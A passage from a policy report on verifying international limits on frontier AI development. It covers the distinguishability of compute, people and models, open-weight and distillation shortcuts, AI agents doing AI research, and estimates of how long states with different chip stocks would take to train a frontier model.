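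The results mostly fit the theory. In the dead zone, arms control failed in every case except biotechnology, and the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing verification system. Among the hard-to-distinguish but narrowly used technologies, treaties with inspections came to cover both nuclear and chemical weapons. Governments also limited warships and other widely used but easily recognised weapons. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped the tonnage of capital ships without providing for inspections, because intelligence services could recognise a warship under construction.

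This evidence is only suggestive. Vaynman and Volpe graded the technologies and also judged why the talks succeeded or failed. They ran no statistical test, and only five cases fall in the dead zone. They also concede that several cases are weak evidence either way. For example, governments had other reasons not to limit early firearms, and the victors in a war imposed the airship limits on the countries they defeated.

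The technologies that changed grade are more convincing evidence, because the same governments were negotiating before and after the change. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles in 1964, Soviet space rockets and missiles shared boosters and launch sites. The Americans asked for extensive inspections of both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the designs had diverged. Space rockets were larger and flew from well-known launch centres, while missiles sat in silos. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed limits on missiles. Better spy satellites and a more even nuclear balance also helped, but in a 1971 estimate the Americans attributed their confidence to the visible differences between the rockets.

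Satellites, by contrast, became harder to inspect for weapons. In the 1960s, American intelligence was confident that it could recognise a Soviet bomb in orbit, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons there, has no verification provisions. In the 1970s, spacecraft became able to manoeuvre and dock, and a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Satellites also became part of ordinary military operations and commercial life, so inspecting one could reveal a great deal about both.

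The United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed to ban anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. The Soviets repeatedly asked to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. The Americans considered it a civilian vehicle but could not find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban could not be verified, because some systems built for other missions could also attack satellites, and that the disclosures involved in cooperative monitoring could create an unacceptable risk. Hostility alone can't explain these failures, because the two countries signed a missile treaty in June 1979 and another, with very intrusive inspections, in 1987.

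The Carter administration made a verifiable ban on anti-satellite weapons its official policy in 1978, yet its senior officials thought verification would be extremely difficult. A wish to keep the weapons explains their doubts less well than it explains the Reagan administration's. The United States was developing an anti-satellite missile, which it tested against a satellite in 1985, and wanting to keep it may well account for some of what the Reagan administration said about verification.

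### The forecast for AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. They argue that military AI systems will probably look like civilian ones and that any sign of their purpose will be hidden in the code, so inspectors would need access to the systems' inner workings. Governments would refuse, since AI will be part of so many other military and commercial systems that even a limited inspection could reveal secrets about them. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments try to regulate conduct instead of capability.

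AI is not among Vaynman and Volpe's 24 technologies, so applying their record to it is an extrapolation. In their online appendix, they briefly grade semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and widely used, which looks bad for any agreement that relies on counting chips. However, these grades are illustrations with no case studies behind them, and they left both technologies out of their main data because neither is a weapon.

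Like Dasdan's claim, the forecast is about telling military AI from civilian AI, which a limit on the size of training runs does not require. Vaynman and Volpe themselves expect that when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart but the technology is narrowly used, governments will limit the part they can monitor. AI is widely used, so the disclosure problem remains, but the detection problem may be a good deal smaller than their forecast implies.

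*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) goes further and suggests that compute limits could also be a basis for controlling military AI. This depends on the hypothesis that computing power tracks specific risks more closely in military systems than in AI generally, which the paper leaves to future research to confirm. Hickey gives a reason for doubt, observing in 2024 that the AI models armed forces already used were mostly of older kinds that need far less compute than a frontier model. If that is still true of most weapons, a limit on large training runs would not affect them. Such an agreement might prevent a frontier programme, but its supporters should not promise that it would also control military AI.

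### What inspectors would learn in a data centre

In August 2026, Daley (2026) examined the disclosure problem more closely in *Proving the Negative*. Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, imagines an agreement between the United States and China under which each must declare in advance any training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it. Neither would have to stop, but each would get a warning of what the other is doing. Daley thinks this is easier to agree on than a cap.

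He places the large clusters that train frontier models somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. Like a silo, a cluster of thousands of advanced chips is a big industrial installation, and it needs a lot of power, cooling and networking. Experiments support the comparison with silos. In simulations, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, detected at least 96% of training runs from a data centre's power use when the operator wasn't trying to hide them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip and told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy. Neither team has yet tried its method on a working data centre, let alone one whose operator had a state's help in hiding. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements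 About AI Development* (2025) treats well-resourced states as the main threat to such agreements.

But the same cluster may also do commercial work, intelligence analysis and military research, which makes it more like a biotechnology plant whose fermenter could be producing beer, vaccines or germs for a weapon. To check that a run stayed under the threshold, a monitor might ask how many chips there are, how they connect, how busy they are and what they are computing. Daley argues that the answers would also reveal secrets, including how quickly the country could mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process.

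At Seaborg's centrifuge plant, inspectors could weigh the uranium without learning how the machines worked. Daley wants something similar for AI, which he calls filterability. An inspector should learn only whether the country is complying, and the country should be able to check what the inspector collected and kept. He says nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that the chips themselves could verify compliance while preserving privacy, arguing that present methods would require a degree of openness that could compromise national security.

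Daley thinks better technology could even make agreement harder. A long series of bare compliance reports might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially if a rival combined it with satellite images, hiring data and power use. A country that fears this will hand over less. Its rival will then be less sure that it is complying and will ask for more access, which will make the country more afraid of spying. Politicians who dislike the agreement can use the remaining doubt to demand a stricter standard.

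He cites the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests as a precedent. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, but neither number was based on a technical calculation. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required on-site inspections.

This is a plausible account of how talks could fail, but the test ban shows only part of the cycle. The two sides were divided in 1963 for other reasons, not because improved instruments had made matters worse. West Germany accepted nuclear inspections despite its fear of spying, although the nuclear industry was much easier to isolate than a cloud company's data centres are. Daley also assumes that both countries want a warning. If one of them thinks that a small lead in AI could become permanent, it will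 not want to tell the other how far ahead it is, however good the filter is.

### The same data centre in two countries

Vaynman and Volpe, like Hickey, treat distinguishability mainly as a fact about the technology. Kot (2025) argues in an Oxford master's thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, that it also depends on the country. If a government has a lot of control over its private companies, and its civilian and military industries share a lot, outsiders will treat its civilian technology as military. Kot points out that the United States worries much less about Taiwan's dominance in advanced chips than about China's rise in technology.

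This contributes to a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety look threatening to others, who respond in kind. Kot traces one through American export controls. From the 1990s the United States generally approved sales to China for civilian use and refused those that would directly help its armed forces. As officials lost confidence that they could tell the two apart, they moved towards restricting the whole country, as with the chip rules of October 2022.

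Kot studies a single case and uses the strictness of Washington's export controls to measure how threatened it felt. Rivalry could have produced both the controls and the suspicion of Chinese companies. He acknowledges that he is describing perceptions and that American views of China may partly reflect how Americans see themselves. He also acknowledges that scholars have found public and private institutions more closely mixed in American defence innovation than in China's.

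Even so, Kot's argument matters for latency, because a state can break out with its companies' chips and engineers only if it can command them. He lists signs of such control that outsiders can check, including state shareholdings, party organisations inside firms, defence contracts and who appoints the directors. By these measures the host, the imaginary state full of foreign-owned data centres, looks less threatening than it does by chip count. A full-industry state that closely controls its firms looks more threatening, and its rivals will probably want more inspection before they trust its promise.

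How easily inspectors can tell civilian from military use can also change with the technology, as it did for rockets and satellites. A factory full of 3D printers gives an inspector fewer clues than one with moulds and special tools, because the same printer can make a part for a reactor or for a weapon. But printers work from digital files and could keep a record of everything they make, which would help an honest country show that it is following the rules. Changes in AI chips could likewise make inspection easier or harder.

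### People, compute and models graded separately

AI is too broad to grade as a whole, because a frontier programme draws on people, compute and models, which are very different to inspect. Hickey has graded data, algorithms and compute for distinguishability, but has not graded each one separately for integration. The grades below are this report's own judgement. They use Vaynman and Volpe's criteria, except that distinguishability here means how easily an inspector could tell a forbidden frontier programme from permitted work, whether or not either is military.

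| Input | Distinguishability | Integration | Nearest case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | Very low | High | Dead zone |
| Compute, all AI chips | Low | High | Dead zone |
| Compute, large connected clusters | Medium, with access | Medium to high | Between nuclear technology and the dead zone |
| Models, weights kept secret | Very low | High | Dead zone |
| Models, open-weight | Very low | High, but with few secrets to disclose | None of the four |

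People who train frontier models have the same education, software and offices as people who train commercial ones, and they can change projects within days. Interviewing them would still reveal a good deal about their employers. Nuclear inspectors tracked uranium rather than what physicists knew, and the treaty survived even though thousands of engineers understood centrifuges. The low grade for people would make an AI agreement unworkable only if the agreement relied on monitoring people.

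Models pose a harder problem for inspectors. They are easy to move and adapt unseen, and they are also hard to assess. Hickey notes that testers have to draw out a model's abilities because nobody can tell in advance what they are. An inspector with a copy of secret weights would also have the developer's main product. Inspecting open-weight models would disclose very little, but it would also achieve very little, because anyone may already have a copy.

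Compute is the most inspectable part of AI, but only partly so. Vaynman and Volpe's four attributes mostly count against it. Permitted and forbidden work use the same chips in similar buildings, and an operator can switch a suitably connected cluster to a new job with software. Size is the exception, since a frontier run needs a large cluster, which is hard to hide. Five American companies hold most of the world's AI compute, which leaves fewer places to visit, but each place serves many customers with secrets of their own.

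Uranium is also easier to account for than compute. A bomb's worth of fuel and a large training run can each be a small share of the total. Making 25 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment takes 535 kg at 4.5%, about 2% of the 25 tonnes that one large reactor uses in a year. A million H100s at full rated speed could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 28 hours, or 0.3% of a year's capacity. But if somebody takes the uranium, it still exists, and an inspector who arrives a month later can find the shortfall in the accounts. A secret training run leaves the chips unchanged, so a month later the evidence consists of a set of files and whatever records the operator has been unable to alter.

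## What commercial skills and models give a frontier programme

The premise that commercial AI and a frontier programme use the same inputs is close to true for chips, where the main difference is how many a state has. It is less clearly true for people and models. A programmer who connects a chatbot to a bank's website could not, at short notice, replace an engineer who keeps fifty thousand chips working on one training run.

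### Five skills and who practises them

A frontier programme needs at least five skills. Data work covers gathering and filtering raw data, and writing or generating examples for post-training. Large-scale training means running one job for weeks on thousands of chips, noticing when it starts to go wrong, and deciding whether to continue, go back or start again. Cluster engineering means dividing the model among the chips so that they spend little time waiting for each other, and working around chips that fail. Scaling experiments involve training a series of small models to predict how a large one will turn out. Post-training needs people who can design tasks, write software that grades the answers, and tell whether a model has improved or has only learned to score well with the grader.

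Commercial firms practise these skills very unevenly. The table is a judgement based on what each kind of firm has to do for its own product, and individual firms will differ.

| Skill | Builds applications on others' models | Adapts open-weight models | Trains its own models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data work | Small test sets | Yes, in its speciality | Yes, in bulk |
| Large-scale training | No | Short runs | Yes, up to its largest model |
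| Cluster engineering | No | A little | Yes |
| Scaling experiments | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Post-training | A little, often with the supplier's tools | Yes | Yes |

The buyer, the hypothetical state that relies on foreign models, may have thousands of people in the first column and nobody in the last. Those people can get good work out of a model but have never made one. Firms that adapt open-weight models get real practice in two of the five skills, and a programme like Singapore's SEA-LION gets some in a third. Cloud companies don't fit any column because they practise cluster engineering every day but may never train a model. The host therefore has some of that skill on its territory, though the engineers work for foreign owners.

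Only firms that train their own models practise all five, and their experience extends only to the size of the largest model they have trained. An engineer who has run a job on a thousand chips has met most of the problems that come up on fifty thousand, but less often, and some fixes that work at the smaller size fail at the larger one.

The number of people with these skills depends on which jobs are counted. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, gives rough estimates ranging from thousands, counting only the technical staff of frontier AI companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer and everyone who works for an AI chip company. He considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and helped write the draft treaty on superintelligence. He counts people who could advance the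 frontier because he wants to know how many people a treaty would have to monitor.

Because there are only a few tens of thousands of these people worldwide, concentrated in a few companies, most countries have very few, and a thriving AI economy can easily have none. The figure is less informative about the latency of a state that only wants to match existing models. That state can use people who are able to follow a known method, and there must be many more of them, although nobody seems to have counted them. A headcount also doesn't show how fast the others could learn.

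### How much compute a new idea takes

Frontier models improve partly because developers find better methods, so a programme that wants to pass the frontier needs new ideas as well as people who can run a cluster. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much computing power such ideas have taken. It covers 36 innovations in pre-training, the main training stage, that Meta and DeepSeek used in the open-weight models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett used the original paper to add up the operations for every model its researchers had trained, and noted the hardware.

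About half of the 36 innovations took less hardware than eight H100s. The best known of these is the Transformer, the network design behind almost all of today's language models. The 2017 paper that introduced it reports experiments totalling about 4 × 10^19 operations, all on one machine with eight chips of that time. A single H100 at full rated speed could do the same work in about eleven hours. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, but some of these needed a lot of hardware at once. Testing ZeRO, a method that spreads a model across many chips, took the equivalent of fifty H100s.

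If this is right, chips hardly limit a state's ability to come up with new methods. Even the buyer has a thousand H100s, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of eight in the world. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival states.

His figures underestimate what a research programme uses because they leave out failed experiments, the earlier work that each idea built on, and the later tests that showed it still worked in bigger models. They also exclude post-training and everything that closed laboratories have kept to themselves. The hardware needed per innovation has grown about 2.1-fold a year, and on that trend the median idea of 2028 would need around 1,000 H100s, the buyer's entire stock.

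*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) measured how much less compute newer methods need to match the performance of older ones, at different sizes of training run. A previous estimate had put the total efficiency gain for language models between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues' small experiments, combined with published estimates for methods they had not tested, accounted for less than 100-fold.

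They attribute most of the difference to two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. These were the switch from LSTMs, an older design for processing text, to Transformers, and a correction to how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more data. At typical 2023 training budgets, they extrapolate that the two changes together gave a gain of about 1,300-fold, out of a total of 3,360-fold. That is 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply.

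The correction is a good example of something nobody could have learned without expensive training runs. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published advice on how to divide compute between model size and training data, and in 2022 a team at DeepMind showed that developers should be using more data. The two recipes work about equally well at the sizes the OpenAI team had tested. The second does better only in larger runs, so a laboratory confined to small ones would have had little reason to doubt the first.

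Eight chips were enough to invent the Transformer, which appears in both studies. In Gundlach and colleagues' small tests, it was about eight times as efficient as an LSTM. They put the advantage at about 77-fold at 2017 budgets and several hundred-fold at 2023 budgets. A small laboratory could therefore see that the Transformer was better, but not that it would change the field. Scher adds that, according to people in the industry, many ideas that look good in small experiments do badly in large ones, so researchers also need large runs to find out which ideas to drop.

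A state trying to match the frontier mostly benefits from a commercial AI industry, because others have already paid for the large experiments and published many of the results. A state trying to pass the frontier has to run its own. It can easily generate many ideas to test, but it still needs a lot of compute to find the few that matter.

The evidence for this is not very firm. The largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million weights, a tiny fraction of the number in a modern one, and their figures for 2023 depend on extrapolating a difference in slope over several orders of magnitude. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also suggests that developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. Developers short of chips might look for different methods and find them. China provides some support for this. Chan told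 a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that Chinese AI laboratories make efficiency a much more central part of their research than American ones do, largely out of necessity.

Not all the results reach the public, either. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that frontier companies may hold back innovations and data that would otherwise help the rest of the industry, slowing the developers behind them. The Llama and DeepSeek models that Barnett studied were unusually well documented. A state whose engineers have learned from published work may need unpublished methods to close the last of the gap to the frontier.

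### What a state saves by starting from open weights

An open-weight model contains the results of a great deal of this work. A state that starts from one, and not from nothing, saves something at each stage:

1. It does not have to collect and clean the bulk of the training data.
2. It can skip most of the scaling experiments, because the released model already shows a design and a size that work.
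3. It avoids the main training run, including any false starts.
4. It can begin its own post-training from a model that somebody has already post-trained, and concentrate on the abilities it wants to add.

An open-weight model saves a programme less compute than one might expect. Epoch AI estimates that several leading open-weight models of 2025 and early 2026, among them DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, took between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 operations to train. Ten thousand H100s working at 40% of their rated speed would need about 17 days for the upper figure. A state like the builder, with 20,000 H100s, could do such a run, but it probably couldn't quickly repeat the months of data work and experiments that let the developer get the run right.

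A state that uses an open-weight model gets one not far behind the best. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights secret, by an average of four months on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The gap was about 8 points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026). According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the gap between open and closed models had widened slightly since October 2025.

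Four months is probably an underestimate. In cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open-weight model of October 2026, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the frontier. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones, which developers can tune their models to, understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some private tests may exaggerate the gap, though, because testers often run Chinese models through outside companies that may serve them in a degraded form. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, objects that Epoch AI's index uses simple standard set-ups, without the software that coding models are trained to work in. All these comparisons also go by release dates, and closed developers use stronger models internally before releasing them. A lag of four to eight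 months seems reasonable, with the longer figure more likely for the abilities that governments worry about most.

Making reactor fuel at 4.5% enrichment takes 69% of the work needed to make bomb material, but the equivalent figure for AI varies widely with the measure and the starting point. Training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, used about 9% of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5 and about 1% of what it estimates for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI labels both of those estimates speculative. On the Capabilities Index, Kimi K2.5 had covered 79% of the distance from GPT-4, the best model of early 2023, to GPT-5.2 Pro, a leading closed model of December 2025. The choice of GPT-4 as the starting point is arbitrary, and a different one would change the percentage.

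Separative work is an unambiguous measure of progress towards a bomb, because physics fixes both the starting point and the end, and every unit of work done on the fuel counts towards the bomb. Compute is a poor measure of how far an AI developer has got. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4 with an estimated hundredth or so of the compute. Compute also doesn't carry over from one model to the next in the same way. A developer who wants a much larger model usually trains it from the beginning, so most of the compute used for the smaller one doesn't count towards it.

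The comparison with reactor fuel still holds loosely for a state trying to match the frontier, since ordinary commercial ambitions can give it a long head start. The state is better placed in one respect, because it can copy a set of weights as often as it likes, whereas making bomb material uses up the fuel. The comparison mostly fails for a state trying to pass the frontier. An open-weight model helps its new owner reproduce something that already exists, but all the unknown work still lies ahead.

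### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation also saves a state the work of making good training examples. Developers today write questions or tasks like those they want their own model to handle, send them to a stronger model, keep the good answers, and train their model to produce similar ones. They can also have the stronger model grade their own model's attempts or invent tens of thousands of new tasks for reinforcement learning. They need only an account to do this, not the stronger model's weights.

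In a small, early example from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The case comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in The Standard as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Reuters concluded that the practice had since moved from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use in China.

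The most detailed account from a developer is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In February the company accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It counted over 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 13 million for MiniMax, mostly aimed at coding, the use of software tools and multi-step reasoning. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

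American officials then made the charge much broader. On 8 September three agencies, including the National Security Agency, named six Chinese companies in an advisory and called distillation the "critical core" of how those companies develop models, as SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) summarises the accusations against each company. One is that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5, a leading Anthropic model, to train Kimi K3. Kimi K3 came out in July and, according to DW, rivals Fable 5 on key benchmarks. In a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce flatly denies that Chinese companies have distilled American models and argues that the practice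 is common in both countries. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others wrote in July that distillation is an essential and legitimate technique, and Meta said that it had used distillation to train its Muse Glimmer model.

The accusers have an interest in the matter. Anthropic sells the models in question, supports export controls on chips and presents the campaigns as a reason to keep those controls. The company is well placed to count requests, as its report does, but the report does not measure how much the other laboratories' models improved. Interconnects, a newsletter whose author works on open models, tried to estimate the improvement. It judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have made a negligible difference. The exchanges by Moonshot and MiniMax might come to between 150 and 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words), roughly 7 to 20 times the 20 billion in a comparable data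 set behind Olmo 3, an open model. That would be enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully, but Interconnects doesn't consider the exchanges a crucial factor in what the Chinese laboratories can do.

It gives two reasons. The first is that using a stronger model's answers well is itself a research problem, and researchers have often found that a particular teacher unexpectedly makes the student worse. A state therefore needs people with post-training skill before it can gain much from distillation. The second is that the best models depend more and more on reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts. Producing those attempts takes most of the compute, and answers from another model can't replace them.

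Distillation can still make a developer seem to have used less compute than it did. DeepSeek's early 2025 reasoning model, which Dasdan gives as an example of cheap progress, may be such a case. The American advisory alleges that DeepSeek trained the model partly on data distilled from American models, and that DeepSeek's claim to have used very little compute was false. If that is correct, some of the compute behind the model was in American data centres, and the case is weaker evidence that a state can do without chips. Anthropic makes the same point about the industry in general, and adds that large-scale distillation also needs advanced chips.

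Distillation, like diffusion in Gan's model, helps a follower less and less as it catches up. MiniMax's switch within a day shows that a follower can track the leader closely while remaining behind it. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

There are exceptions to this pattern, since a student with good data and fast iteration can overtake its teacher. Interconnects describes a time when Anthropic's mid-sized model, Claude Sonnet, was better than the larger Opus, in large part because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus. But Anthropic owned both models and could use the teacher as much as it wanted, whereas an outsider gets only the answers the supplier chooses to sell, and closed developers now hide much of their models' reasoning. A state might briefly pass the frontier this way between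 the leader's releases, but it would need its own large experiments to keep doing so.

### AI systems that do AI research

All this assumes that people do the research. If AI systems can do it, a state may not need many of the scarce people in Scher's estimate. Developers say this has begun. *When AI Builds Itself*, a June 2026 post by Favaro and Clark of Anthropic, reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. In July OpenAI said that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, saving its researchers several weeks. MiniMax claims that its M2.7 was the first model to assist in its own training, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

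These are companies' statements about their own products, and they measure different things. A share of merged code shows who typed the code but little about who decided what to build. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the 81-page document OpenAI published on Sol's capabilities and safety does not mention the post-training work.

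Their own test is small but independent. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to let them use the central question of each paper. They gave each question to an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use, extra credits for chips and full web access. The original researchers then marked the resulting papers as conference reviewers would.

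The agents did all the engineering, ran the experiments and wrote up the results without human help. Both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like those of the original researchers, but dropped them after tests on small or artificial data sets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When automatic reviewers criticised a study's design, the agents added caveats and carried on with the study. Both agents stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

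Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work they were marking and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and got much the same failures, so a poor set-up is less likely to be the cause. They plan further runs with newer models, including Claude Opus 5. Models have been improving fast, so their result will soon be out of date as evidence of what AI cannot do.

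The engineering half of the result will probably hold up longer. It agrees with other experiments that Kirgis and colleagues list, in which agents beat human experts at tasks with a fixed score, such as speeding up the training of small language models. Much of a frontier programme's work is like this. Software can measure whether a cluster runs faster, a data filter works or a training run is losing time. Decisions about which research direction should get the next ten thousand chips are harder to score.

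This division corresponds to the difference between matching the frontier and passing it. A state that wants to match an existing model mostly knows what to do but lacks people who can do it, and AI systems already do the engineering well. To pass the frontier, a state needs the judgement that AI systems still lack. AI systems that do AI research therefore seem likely to shorten a breakout to the frontier well before they shorten a breakout past it. Nobody has published an attempt to build a large model with a small team and many agents, so the size of either effect is unknown.

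If AI systems do acquire that judgement, a programme will need fewer scarce inputs. Scher expects that once models are good enough at AI research, a programme will need only compute, whereas today it also needs human experts. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that if the best methods pay off only in large runs, even a sudden leap in the quality of algorithms brings large advances only once a developer has accumulated the compute to use them. In both cases, a state's supply of chips would matter more than it does now, and its number of trained people would matter less.

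It also matters whose models do the research. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested run on their suppliers' machines, and a supplier can end the service. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and its withdrawal of two models in June showed that access can end suddenly elsewhere. A state whose engineers depend on a foreign agent would probably lose access soon after an open breakout, when it needed the agent most. In a covert breakout, the state might keep its access, but the supplier would have a record of the work. Anthropic says it traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers from the details of their requests.

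Access can never be cut off completely, however. The laboratories Anthropic accused were in a country where it offers no service, but they reached Claude through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. According to Interconnects, stopping distillation entirely is close to impossible as long as companies sell access to their best models. A state can also keep the answers it has already collected and train on them again.

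Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that a state has already downloaded. If open models lag behind closed ones in research engineering by about as much as they do in other areas, then within about a year anyone should be able to download a model with the skills that Opus 4.8 showed in these tests. After that, having only a thousand chips would hold the buyer back more than its shortage of engineers.

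## How much of a civilian computing fleet could train a frontier model

A training run is a fixed amount of arithmetic, so the chips a state has set a minimum time for completing one:

Breakout time = operations needed / (chips × operations per second per chip × share usefully employed)

The share usefully employed accounts for chips that are idle, waiting for data or running below their rated speed. The formula covers only the final training run, much as most nuclear estimates cover only the production of fissile material. It leaves out the time needed to recruit people, prepare data and post-train the model.

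In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. An H100 is rated at about 10^15 operations a second, but Epoch AI finds that chips in large training runs typically reach 30% to 50% of their rated speed. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 38% to 43% for the largest Llama 3 model, which Meta trained on up to 16,000 H100s. For a team less experienced than Meta's and working in a hurry, 35% seems a reasonable guess.

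The host is the imaginary state with 200,000 H100-equivalents in foreign-owned data centres. Its chips would perform 200,000 × 10^15 × 0.35, or 7 × 10^19, useful operations a second. At that rate, a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations would take 7.1 million seconds, or 83 days. The table gives the results for all four states, and for a smaller and a larger run.

| State | H100-equivalents | 5 × 10^25 operations | 5 × 10^26 operations (Grok 4) | 1.3 × 10^27 operations |
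| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The buyer | 1,000 | 4.5 years | 45 years | 118 years |
| The builder | 20,000 | 83 days | 2.3 years | 5.9 years |
| The host | 200,000 | 8 days | 83 days | 215 days |
| The full-industry state | 1,000,000 | 40 hours | 17 days | 43 days |

### Changing the inputs

The number of operations is the least certain input, because developers of closed models rarely publish it. The smaller run in the table is about the size Epoch AI estimates for Claude Sonnet 4, a mid-sized Anthropic model from 2025, though Epoch labels that estimate speculative. The larger one comes from *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, an informal forum post in which Nesov (2026) guesses that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took about 1.3 × 10^27 operations. If he is right, Grok 4 has not held the record for some time, and the host would need seven months to train a model at the current frontier scale.

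The other inputs matter much less than the number of chips, which differs a thousandfold between the buyer and the full-industry state. Raising the share usefully employed from 35% to 50% cuts the host's time from 83 days to 58, and lowering it to 30% increases the time to 96 days. Some developers do much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles about twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers behind the usual rating. That would roughly halve every time in the table.

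A training run the size of Grok 4's would take about 45,000 H100s a year at 35% of their peak performance. To finish in six months, a state would need about 90,000. The builder has less than a quarter of that number, and the buyer has about a ninetieth.

Chip counts also overstate what a country can use immediately. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 but that only 12 to 16 million were running, because installation takes a quarter or two. If the same share of the host's chips is running, it has 120,000 to 160,000 working chips, and its final run would take 103 to 138 days.

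### Experiments before the final run

Developers run many experiments before they commit to a long training run. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than to the final training runs of its models.

Suppose, for illustration, that a state needs three times as much compute for experiments as for the final run. A breakout targeting Grok 4 would then take 2 × 10^27 operations, which would occupy the full-industry state for 66 days, the host for eleven months and the builder for nine years. The ratio would be lower for a state that only wants to match the frontier and probably higher for one that wants to pass it.

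Skipping the experiments saves time but risks wasting the training run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any other model had used, but testers did not find it much better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train, less than a third of Grok 4's total. Some observers suspect that xAI had fallen behind in training methods.

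More chips also can't speed up all of this work, because the result of one experiment often determines the next one. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, suggest that scaling experiments and "derisking runs", trial runs meant to catch problems early, may partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took more time and much more human effort than expected. For a state with a million chips, the preparation could easily take longer than the 17 days of arithmetic. But a country with its own developers may have done most of the preparation before its government decides anything, since those companies run similar experiments for their commercial models.

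### Chips for training and chips for serving customers

The formula treats every chip in the country as available for one job, but training and inference need different arrangements of chips, and training depends on fast links between them. Meta built a single cluster of 24,000 H100s in servers of eight, with very fast links inside each server and a network of 400 gigabits a second between servers. It used no more than 16,000 of those chips for the main training of Llama 3.

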